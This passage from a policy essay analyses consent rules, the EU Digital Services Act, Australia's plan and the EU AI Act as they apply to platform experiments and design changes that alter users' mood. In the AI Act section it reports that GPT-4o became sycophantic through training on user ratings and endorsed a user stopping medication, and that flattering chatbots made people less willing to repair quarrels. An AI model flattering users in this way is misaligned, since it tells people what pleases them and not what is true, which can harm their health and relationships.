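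The 2023 definition therefore falls most heavily on companies that deliberately try to improve people's mood. A company that ranks posts only for time spent could keep testing as before. Its lawyers might advise against adding a question about sadness, because the question could later look like evidence that the test had been about emotion. A better definition would cover any test that the company could reasonably foresee affecting mood, whatever the test's purpose.

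No version of the DETOUR bill would have required consent for OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update to everyone, because a full release does not divide users into groups. One clause does cover finished products. It would ban interfaces that encourage compulsive use causing distress, anxiety or depression, but only on services, or parts of services, aimed at children. The 2023 text counts people up to 16 as children.

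### Grimmelmann's case from existing law

James Grimmelmann, the law professor who wrote to Maryland's attorney general with Leslie Henry, thinks a 2002 Maryland law already covered Facebook. It requires anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it. Grimmelmann also objected to companies running experiments and academics then analyzing the results, which he called "IRB laundering". If this is acceptable, any professor with a friend at a technology company can avoid review.

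His argument is strong for the emotion experiment, which addressed a general scientific question and almost certainly included people in Maryland. It is weaker for ordinary product tests, because the state law borrows the federal rules and plausibly their definition of research, which arguably excludes such tests. The dating site OkCupid made it harder to argue that its own experiments weren't research by publishing what it had learned about people from them.

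The state law also requires more openness than the federal rules, since it lets people ask to inspect the minutes of review board meetings. But no public enforcement action against either company appears to have followed the letter.

Grimmelmann's reading of Maryland's law supports a consent requirement less directly than the letter suggests. A company that must follow the Common Rule can also use its exceptions, including a board's power to waive consent. The law clearly requires board review for research of this kind, but the board might have let Facebook proceed without asking users.

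### Whether a board could have waived consent in 2012

The current Common Rule sets five conditions for a waiver, and a study must meet all of them. (The version in force in 2012 lacked the third condition, on identifiable data.)

The risk must be minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. For most adults, a week with fewer cheerful posts meets this condition. A board could not assume the same for a 14-year-old or for someone with severe depression, and Facebook's paper mentions no attempt to exclude either. Nobody knew before the experiment how small the effect would be, so a board could have required Facebook to limit the sample to adults, hide at most a small share of positive posts at first, and stop if people's posts became much more negative.

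The research must also be impracticable without the waiver, which Facebook would have struggled to show. Nyhan and colleagues later got consent from more than 23,000 Facebook users without revealing which group they were in. To detect an effect of 0.02 SD, Facebook needed about 39,000 people in each of the emotion experiment's four groups, or 156,000 in all. If only 1% of those invited took part, it would have needed about 16 million invitations. It had more than 800 million monthly users and could put a message in their feeds almost for free. Facebook could still have argued that volunteers differ from other users, which is a real scientific drawback, but university psychologists routinely accept it.

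If the study uses identifiable private data, researchers must show that they could not practicably do the study without that data. This condition should not have been an obstacle, because the software had to identify each account it filtered, and the researchers could work with results stripped of names.

The waiver must not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Users had no right to see every post, since Facebook already left most posts out of their feeds. But they might reasonably have expected Facebook to choose posts for their benefit or its own profit, not to test what happened when it hid friends' good news. A review board could have decided either way.

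Finally, participants should receive more information afterwards where appropriate. Facebook could have sent a short notice explaining what it had hidden and why, and offered to delete the person's data from the analysis. This was the easiest condition to meet, but Facebook's paper mentions no such notice.

A board could therefore have defended waiving consent for a smaller experiment on adults who were notified at the end, if it accepted that using only volunteers would have distorted the results. It should not have waived consent for the experiment Facebook ran. Boards can be more lenient than this, and one did waive consent for Facebook's voting experiment.

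### Five ways to ask users

The main forms of consent differ in timing and scope, in what users know when the experiment starts, and in how easily they can refuse.

| Form | What users know beforehand | How they can refuse | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | At most, that the company does research | Leave the service | None |
| General opt-in | What kinds of experiment may happen | Do nothing | Volunteers only, but for many studies |
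| Consent to each study | Purpose, length and risks of this study | Decline the invitation | Volunteers only, recruited each time |
| Opt-out | The same, if they read the notice | Change a setting | Loses only those who object |
| Debriefing afterwards | Nothing | Withdraw their data later | None during the experiment |

Terms of service are the weakest form of consent. A user who disagrees has to give up the whole service, including contact with friends, and the wording is too general to help anyone decide.

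Asking people to consent to each study gives them the most control, but it cannot work for everything a platform tests. If a company runs hundreds of tests a year and asks about each, people will soon press "agree" without reading, as they do with cookie notices. It is better to ask only about the few studies likely to affect mood, because people have a reason to read those requests.

A general opt-in suits a company that runs such studies often. Users could join a research panel once, choose whether to take part in experiments on emotion, and leave at any time. The panel could be large enough to detect small effects because the company would recruit it once and reuse it. However, it would still contain only volunteers, and their consent would be weaker for studies devised after they joined. The 2023 DETOUR text seems to rule out a very general opt-in, because it requires consent for "a specific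 act or practice".

An opt-out keeps the sample close to the whole population, which matters if the people most likely to be harmed are also the least likely to volunteer. But users who don't opt out may simply have missed the notice, which is a far more serious problem when the company plans to show people sadder posts than when it is testing button colours.

Debriefing alone only explains an experiment to participants, who can't refuse one that has already ended. But it lets them complain, withdraw their data and learn why they may have felt worse during the experiment. Having to debrief participants also gives a company a reason not to run an experiment it would be ashamed to explain. Debriefing works best alongside another form of consent, as in the Bluesky experiment by Brady and colleagues.

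### Meyer's objection that a release is also an experiment

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks critics of company experiments are often angry at the wrong thing. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she describes an "A/B illusion": when an experiment compares an existing practice, A, with an alternative, B, people assume that only those who get B are taking a risk, even if A is also untested and so carries a risk too. Before its 2012 experiment, Facebook did not know whether its ordinary feed, which everyone was already getting, made people unhappy.

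She and her colleagues later tested how people judge such comparisons. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) combined 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps and can print the steps on their badges or hang them on a poster. Participants rated how appropriate it was to use the badge for everyone, use the poster for everyone, or randomly assign patients to one or the other and compare the results. They often rated the random comparison as less appropriate than either policy alone, even when there was no reason to prefer one policy. The pattern was about as strong among people with more education.

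Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages can create this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose Ann rates the badge 5 and the poster 2, while Ben rates the badge 2 and the poster 5. Each policy averages 3.5. If both judge an experiment by the option they like less, they each rate it 2, well below either policy's average, even though neither objects to testing itself. In *Critical Condition*, their own studies of company experiments, the three researchers found that people disliked an experiment no more than its worst option. If people accepted all the options, they accepted the experiment too, even when it was run without consent.

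Meyer's group then asked the same people to rate both policies and the experiment, which avoids the problem with averages. Some participants rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, 2020), so the aversion is real in some people. How common it is remains disputed. Nina Mazar and colleagues published a further challenge in 2023, *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*.

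For the 2012 experiment, the explanation from Mislavsky and colleagues seems at least as good as aversion to testing. Many people would reject hiding friends' happy posts as a permanent policy, so they could object to this experiment without objecting to experiments in general. Meyer's argument is strongest when a company might seriously adopt either version. Facebook might have considered hiding negative posts, since it worried that such posts kept people away, but it is much less likely that anyone planned to release a feed with fewer positive ones.

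Her point about consistency is still right, but it supports more than one conclusion. Someone who objects to an A/B test of two feeds but accepts the release of either one untested can become consistent by accepting the test or by asking for more scrutiny of the release.

### Friends who never agreed

Even if everyone in an experiment consented, the experiment could affect other people through them, and those people would not have consented. In Facebook's 2010 voting experiment, the researchers roughly estimated that 82% of the additional votes came from people who voted because a close friend had seen the message.

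The emotion experiment could affect participants' friends in two ways. Someone whose feed lost positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and friends read what they wrote. Someone who announced an engagement might also have received fewer congratulations because Facebook had hidden the post from some friends. The experiment filtered the feeds of 689,003 people or removed posts at random. If they had 149 friends each, the average in the voting study, they had about 103 million friendships in total. Many of these overlap, and the effect on any one friend must have been tiny, but asking all those friends for consent was never realistic.

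Chatbots create the same problem, but for fewer people. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel. Even if the user agreed to the study, it could also affect the other person in the quarrel, who did not.

The Common Rule does little to protect the friends of people in an experiment, because a friend about whom researchers collect no information is not a human subject. A company's board could ask who else an experiment is likely to affect, and how. The board could also keep the test small. If a platform changes the feeds of 1% of users at random, someone with 149 friends will have one or two friends, on average, whose feeds have changed.

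A small test, though, can miss effects of a full release, when all 149 friends have the new feed and their moods may affect one another. A platform can study these effects by changing the feed in whole cities at once and comparing them with other cities, but that experiment reaches many more people who know each other. Individual consent can't settle how much of this experimentation is acceptable, so somebody has to decide for the people affected, whether that is a board with outside members, a regulator or a legislature.

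### Rules that reward untested releases

A law that regulates only experiments gives companies a reason to skip them. Suppose a service with 100 million users plans a feed that may make people sadder. It could test the feed on 1% of them for a week and drop it if the results are bad, which adds up to one million weeks of exposure. Or it could release the feed to everyone and withdraw it after four weeks of complaints, which adds up to 400 million. Under the 2021 DETOUR text, the company would need consent from the million people in the test but could release the feed to everyone without asking.

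The second outcome is also optimistic, because it assumes somebody notices. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was blatant. Nobody could detect a shift of 0.02 SD in sadness without a control group, so the company might never withdraw the feed.

Companies would keep testing, since they use tests to find out what earns money. They would probably keep testing for clicks and drop studies of feelings, particularly under a definition like the one in the 2023 text.

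Congress is now considering a similar rule for minors. The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 29 June 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). By the Service's summary, one part of the bill would ban covered platforms from doing market or product research on users they know to be minors, with limited exceptions. The ban would also apply if a platform deliberately avoided finding out a user's age. It would protect teenagers from being test subjects for more compelling feeds. But unless the exceptions cover safety research, it could also stop a platform from checking whether a new feature makes teenagers miserable before releasing it to them.

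Minnesota requires social media platforms to disclose their experiments rather than get users' consent. Since July 2025, the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) has required them to publish a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, with its conditions and results. It covers platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state (Minnesota Legislature, *Scope; Exclusions*), so it reaches far smaller companies than the DETOUR bill would have. A 2026 amendment, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, keeps the requirement.

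Publishing a result takes much less work than asking a million people for consent, so this rule gives companies less reason to avoid tests than a consent requirement would. But the results they must publish concern whether users viewed or engaged with certain kinds of content, such as posts they consider low in quality or posts that break the platform's rules. A platform that found its new feed made people sadder could leave that out and still comply. It is also unclear how far platforms have complied. Requiring them to publish any measured effect on mood would be a small change to the text, though a company could still avoid disclosure by not measuring mood.

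To remove that incentive, a law would have to apply to the change itself. Before altering the feeds or chatbots of millions of people, a platform would have to assess the likely effect on their mood, whether or not it ran an experiment. An A/B test with consenting users would be one way to meet the requirement, and a company that skipped the test would need other evidence that the change was safe.

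## Feed design under European and Australian rules: TikTok, Instagram and Facebook

The European Union already has a law that applies to a change itself, whether or not the company tests it first. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the largest online services to look for systemic risks, meaning society-wide harms, and to reduce those they find. Harm to mental well-being is on the list. These duties cover finished products as well as studies, and they don't depend on consent. A company need not ask users before changing a feed, and it can't escape the duties by asking. (EU data protection law has its own rules on consent.)

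The European Commission enforces these duties. In 2026 it issued three preliminary findings on feed design, two about TikTok and one about Instagram and Facebook. A preliminary finding is a formal statement that the Commission suspects a breach, and the company may answer it before any final decision.

### What the DSA requires

The duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026).

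| Article | Duty or power | What it means for a change that affects mood |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before some launches | The company must consider how its ranking could harm well-being |
| 35 | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks | The company may have to alter the ranking |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | An outside firm checks the company's work |
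| 38 | Offer a version of each feed "not based on profiling" | Users can leave the personalized feed |
| 40 | Give researchers access to data | Outsiders can look for harms the company missed |
| 42 | Publish the assessment and the audit | The public can see the company's reasoning |
| 74 | The Commission may fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Ignoring a risk can cost more than fixing it |

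Article 34 of the DSA covers risks from the "design or functioning" of a company's service, including its algorithms. The relevant harm is "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". A shift of 0.02 SD isn't serious for any one person, so a company could argue that it need not consider such a shift. But the same provision also covers the protection of public health, and a small shift across 100 million people might qualify as a public health problem, though the DSA does not settle this.

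Each company must also have a compliance department independent of its operations. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the head of that department reports directly to the company's management body, may warn it about systemic risks, and cannot be removed without that body's approval. This is more protection than Facebook is known to have given its research review committee, but the compliance head still has no power to stop a launch.

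Companies must publish their risk assessments within three months of receiving the auditor's report. They may leave confidential information out of the public version, but they must send the full version to regulators with their reasons for the cuts.

Researchers can apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status to request internal data for studies of systemic risk. Some can also get data that is already public on the platform, though the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over this access in October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. Neither route lets researchers alter anyone's feed, so they still could not run the kind of experiment that needs a browser extension on X.

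### Whether an A/B test or a ranking change triggers an assessment

A company must assess the risks every year and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on them. The DSA defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical impact", and Article 34 does not mention A/B tests.

A major new feature clearly can trigger the duty. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app whose reward programme gave users points for watching and liking videos. It suspected that TikTok had launched the programme in France and Spain without first assessing whether it was addictive. TikTok suspended the programme within days and later promised not to bring it back. In January 2026 the Commission raised a similar issue with X over its chatbot Grok, asking whether X had done an assessment before launching a feature that changed the platform's risks (PPC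 Land's *Systemic risk*).

A ranking change is harder to classify. Replacing a chronological feed with a personalized one would surely count as a new function. But a company that only gives predicted replies more weight could say it has adjusted an existing function, even though the change might affect mood more than a new button would. The yearly assessment should still cover the altered ranking, but by then users may have had it for months.

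An A/B test on 1% of users probably does not trigger a separate assessment, because the company can say that it has not yet deployed anything and that such a small test cannot have a critical impact. Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment would probably have avoided an assessment for the same reasons. Regulators could ask about such tests afterwards, since Article 40 lets them require a company to explain how it tests its algorithms. The DSA's gap is therefore roughly the opposite of the DETOUR bill's, and probably less harmful, because the DSA does not discourage a company from trying a change on a few people first.

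The bigger weakness is that the company itself predicts whether the impact will be critical. A company that expects a change to be subtle, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, would see no need for a special assessment.

The question will soon matter for chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT, Reddit and the games platform Roblox under the DSA's strictest rules, and they have until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). Because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that the duties don't cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search, which include many of the most personal ones.

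### Infinite scroll and autoplay

On 6 February 2026, the Commission made its first finding on feed design, which concerned what it calls TikTok's addictive design. The finding covers four features: infinite scroll, which keeps loading videos; autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap; push notifications; and highly personalized recommendations. About 170 million people in the EU use TikTok, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

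The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says constant new content puts users' brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use. It accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, including how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also considers TikTok's countermeasures too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommendations.

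TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and said it would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

On 10 July the Commission made nearly the same accusations against Meta over Instagram and Facebook. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about minors' night-time use and had not considered how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. Teenagers could easily dismiss even the time limits that Meta set for them by default. The Commission also gave little weight to tips and links on a separate safety page. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks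 and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Meta may inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing.

Both findings are mainly about behaviour. Someone who opens an app 40 times a day may be using it compulsively, but that doesn't mean they feel worse. Meta's 2020 deactivation study is the best evidence linking app use to how people feel, but it can't show what turning off autoplay alone would do. People might feel better, or they might tap "next" a little more often and feel the same.

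### The "rabbit hole" finding against TikTok

The finding of 6 November 2026 deals more directly with mood. It concerns TikTok's main feed, "For You". When someone watches several videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the algorithm treats this as interest and recommends more, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The user watches some of those too, which strengthens the signal. The Commission says the resulting "rabbit holes" can increase sadness and anxiety, lower self-esteem and aggravate eating disorders (The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026)).

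Officials told reporters that the EU's accusation against TikTok was the first time its regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". One such video is harmless to most people, but regulators allege that seeing hundreds in a row causes harm.

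In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for the runs of videos known as rabbit holes, and accepts that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. But TikTok grouped this risk with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges under "Online Engagement Risks", and rated the category as a whole medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that a reader cannot tell from these ratings how likely or how severe TikTok thought rabbit holes were, for adults or for minors.

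TikTok's main countermeasure is "dispersion", software meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The risk assessment doesn't specify how many similar videos are too many. TikTok supported its lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed under its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola notes, dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removal figures can't show whether it works. A useful figure would be how often TikTok recommends a fifth video about loneliness to a user who has watched four.

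The Commission concluded that dispersion did not reduce repetition enough. It said that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over what users say they want. It wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on users' stated preferences, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

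TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok could test that claim by randomly showing some users a prompt to press "not interested" and counting the similar videos they get over the following month.

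By December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have made a final decision on any of the three findings. Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that earlier cases had taken a year or more from this stage. If ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025, a 6% fine would be about $11 billion. The Commission may instead accept binding promises, as it did in December 2025 when it closed a separate case about TikTok's advertising.

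Slow enforcement is a problem for a law meant to protect people from product changes. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took nearly two years to reach the first finding on design, while the feed kept running. The TikTok Lite case moved much faster, probably because the Commission threatened to suspend a new feature that TikTok could easily give up.

### A control group without a safety feature

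Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of TikTok videos about sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review, which Bloomberg reported and Martin summarizes, found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. US senators demanded an explanation from the company in August 2026.

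One death can't show that the changes would have prevented it. The case still raises a consent problem that Facebook's emotion experiment did not, because TikTok's control group kept the old feed while other users got a safer one. Michelle Meyer's defence of company testing applies here, since TikTok could not have learned whether the changes worked without a control group.

That defence justifies a small group for a short time. On a service with 170 million users, 10% is 17 million people, hundreds of times as many as needed to detect an effect of 0.02 SD. Studying rare outcomes requires larger groups, but a company could still leave out minors and set a stopping rule that ends the test once the feature has proved useful. In the EU today, withholding a safety measure from millions of users would also be hard to reconcile with Article 35, which requires effective measures against a known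 risk.

### The Commission's evidence of harm

The Commission says its findings on addictive design draw on the companies' risk assessments and internal data, a review of scientific research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. For the November finding, it analyzed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. Officials said they had enough information without access to the exact algorithm.

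Analysing videos can establish what a feed shows, but learning how it makes people feel requires comparing users who get repetitive feeds with similar users who don't. The Commission's announcements describe no such comparison and give no estimate of how many people fall into rabbit holes or how much worse they feel. Officials said their test methods had to stay secret so that platforms could not game them. That is a fair reason to hide the details of a test account, but it does little to justify withholding the results.

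The Commission may not need such an estimate to win. Article 34 requires companies to assess foreseeable harm, so the Commission can win by showing that TikTok did not assess it properly. Isola's account of the removal figures is good evidence of this. The demands for specific redesigns need more support, since they assume the new design would be better for users.

### Australia's plan to make ranking opt-in

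Australia's government has chosen a simpler approach. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* in September 2026 that the government was going ahead with a plan to make social media algorithms opt-in, so people would get a chronological feed unless they asked for a ranked one. The plan was not yet in force. It is separate from Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025.

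Article 38 of the DSA already gives Europeans the option of a feed without profiling, but they usually have to look for it. Australia's plan would make that kind of feed the default. Hutchinson says this could give users more control and show them less material that provokes anxiety or anger. Platforms reply that people say they prefer a chronological feed but use the service less when they get one.

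The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram supports the platforms on that point, but its published results don't include mood, and the later experiment on X measured life satisfaction instead. There is therefore decent evidence that Australia's default would reduce time spent on the platforms, but almost no evidence on whether it would make people feel better.

A default is also weaker than an assignment in an experiment, because people who miss the ranked feed will switch it back on. They may include the heavy users whom the government most wants to help. Others would probably follow accounts the algorithm had shown them earlier, as happened on X, so the new feed would keep part of the old one.

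The plan comes closer than the DSA to asking for consent, because users would get a ranked feed only if they chose it. But they would be consenting to ranking in general, so a platform could presumably change the ranking later without asking again.

Australia could learn a lot by introducing the default in stages. If platforms switched randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else and asked both groups about their mood, the government would have the estimate that the 2020 study did not provide. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, reports that the Stanford Social Media Lab is already working with the government to evaluate the under-16 ban. The lab's director, Jeff Hancock, co-authored Facebook's emotion experiment.

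### American juries and settlements

US courts have dealt with feed design mainly through lawsuits filed after the harm. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so plaintiffs have focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their design had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million in total. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety. Meta disputed both verdicts.

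TikTok settled with the Los Angeles plaintiff before the trial and later settled in Alabama. Commission officials told reporters that the Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

The Los Angeles verdict is compatible with an average effect near zero in the experiments, because a jury decides whether a product probably harmed one person, who may have been unusually vulnerable and used it for many hours a day. A verdict comes years after the design decision, but the prospect of thousands of similar claims could make companies more careful about later designs.

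### Objections to the European approach

**Weak evidence of average harm.** Nowak describes a lack of clear evidence that social media harms most adolescents, and the average benefits of leaving Facebook or Instagram are small. The Commission responds that it is concerned with repeated exposure and with vulnerable users, whose harm can be hidden in an average. Suppose a feed lowers the mood of 1% of its users by 0.5 SD and does not affect anyone else. On a service with 170 million users, 1.7 million people would be substantially worse off, but the average would fall by only 0.005 SD. An experimenter would need about 630,000 people in each group to detect that change, and none of the studies with consenting participants came close to that size.

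This shows that a serious harm could go unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that one exists. It is a good reason to require platforms to study the people with the most repetitive feeds, since only platforms can easily find them, but a weaker reason to remove infinite scroll for everybody. Of the changes the Commission wants, regular testing and more weight for stated preferences have the best support, because users in the Twitter audit said the political posts selected for engagement made them feel worse.

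The DSA lists systemic risks without defining "systemic risk". PPC Land reports that academic critics think this leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding against Meta "contestable" and sees the announcement as partly symbolic. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European Board's first report on these risks also has gaps.

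Broad wording is useful because a law that banned infinite scroll by name would miss whatever replaced it. But it also means TikTok can't know in advance whether ten similar videos in a row are acceptable, or 50. The Commission could publish a measure of repetition and the level at which it would ask questions, without revealing its testing method. It proposed more specific rules in September 2026. Its KIDS Act (unrelated to the American bill of the same name) would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children.

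**Free expression.** The US government has criticized the EU's rules as censorship and threatened tariffs, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. Commission officials reply that the November case is not about removing content. Every video would indeed stay online and searchable, but a feed that limits videos about sadness gives their makers a smaller audience. Some of those makers may be describing their own depression to viewers who find the videos comforting. Article 34 of the DSA requires companies to consider freedom of expression, among other rights, in their risk assessments.

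The Commission's preferred remedy, a feed that follows users' stated preferences, avoids much of the conflict because it leaves the choice with the user. It does not resolve the case of someone with an eating disorder who sincerely asks for more weight-loss videos. The platform would have to decide whether to follow the request or protect that person, and the Commission has not said in its announcements which it should do.

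## Laws on manipulative and companion AI: the EU, California, New York and China

The DSA makes the largest online services manage risks. The EU's AI Act bans a few kinds of AI, however many people use them. Its ban on harmful manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025 and could in principle cover both a ranking algorithm and a chatbot. California, New York and China have written narrower rules for companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant.

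### The elements of the EU's manipulation ban

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They don't bind courts, but the national authorities that enforce the ban will probably start from them. An authority has to establish every element in the table.

| Element | What the guidelines require |
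|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Purpose or effect | Either is enough, so nobody need have intended the result |
| Distorted behaviour | The effect on behaviour is substantial, "rather than a minor influence" |
| Impaired decision | People become much less able to make an informed decision, and take one they would not otherwise have taken |
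| Significant harm | The changed behaviour causes serious harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to |

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* includes this condition and concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective.

The causal link matters most for mood, because the harm has to come through something the person does. The guidelines give an example of a manipulative technique in which an AI system plays background audio or shows images that make people anxious. The ban covers this if the anxiety changes their behaviour "to the point of creating significant harm". It would not apply if the audio made people miserable for a month without changing their behaviour.

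A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly.

### A feed that makes many people slightly sadder

Suppose a ranking algorithm promotes sad posts because people linger over them, and this lowers the mood of 100 million users by 0.02 SD. The ban could still apply even if the platform showed that it never meant to sadden anyone. The platform could argue that ranking is not a manipulative technique, since users can see every post. A regulator might answer that users cannot see how the algorithm has changed the mix, and either argument could succeed.

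The regulator would probably fail to prove its case, because most users would feel very slightly worse but make the decisions they would have made anyway. The regulator could argue that users decided to keep scrolling, but it would have to show that the feed had substantially reduced their ability to choose. An extra minute on the app is weak evidence of that.

It would also fail the harm requirement. The guidelines list the number of people affected among the factors that make harm significant, but they also say that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". A shift of 0.02 SD is not material or significant for any one person, even if it affects 100 million people. The DSA differs most clearly on this point, because under it a company may have to consider a small shift across a large population as a matter of public health.

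The ban could more easily cover a feed that has a large effect on a few people. The guidelines say that short-lived harm counts for more if it recurs often, and that psychological harm can build up over time. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they may consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized. A teenager who stops eating after their feed fills with videos about extreme dieting has made a harmful decision, but the regulator would still have to show that the feed contributed to it.

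A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. It does not list loneliness or recent bereavement.

Companies may also alter moods deliberately if no serious harm is likely. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, mentions two of the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause such harm. One is a music service whose recommendations steer people away from depressing songs. The other is a companion chatbot designed to be more engaging without manipulating or deceiving users.

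### A chatbot that learns to flatter

A flattering chatbot comes closer to falling under the ban. The guidelines say that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example through training on human feedback. A developer that rewards a model for thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could therefore satisfy the first element by accident. It would argue that the flattery was incidental and that it had taken appropriate measures against serious harm. That defence would be weak if the developer knew about sycophancy and had no test for it.

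The harder element to prove is that the chatbot changed a decision, because a flattering chatbot mostly approves of what people already want to do. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. The potential harm is serious, but OpenAI could argue that the user had already decided. A regulator would need evidence of what people do when the chatbot disagrees with them.

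Cheng and colleagues provide evidence of this kind for quarrels. They found that sycophantic answers made people 10% less willing to repair a relationship after a real conflict, which suggests that flattery can change people's decisions as well as reinforce them. But being less willing to repair a relationship is not the same as deciding against it, a 10% fall may count as minor influence, and most quarrels do not lead to significant harm.

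The ban in Article 5(1)(a) would not cover some effects of flattery, even if they were large. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives, though their behaviour towards other people apparently had not changed. If further research confirms this effect, it will be a harm that the ban does not cover.

The ban would cover severe cases. The guidelines describe a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. They also say that harm need only be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before anyone dies. But it needs to know how the chatbot affects users, and the developer has most of that information.

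Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, thinks existing EU rules are insufficient for chatbots that carry advertising. He argues that OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT creates the same incentives that degraded social media, in a product whose risks are harder for users and regulators to detect. He wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to address those incentives, which would avoid having to prove that a particular flattering answer changed a particular person's decision.

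### Manipulation in the EU's code of practice

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, and those who sign must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. This is the risk that a model could help someone distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

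The code therefore gives more weight to scale than the ban does, and calls for developers to look for the risk before anyone has been harmed. But changing beliefs or behaviour is different from changing mood. A developer could test thoroughly whether its model persuades people, as researchers have done in several experiments on AI persuasion, without checking whether talking to it leaves them sadder.

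### Companion chatbots in California and New York

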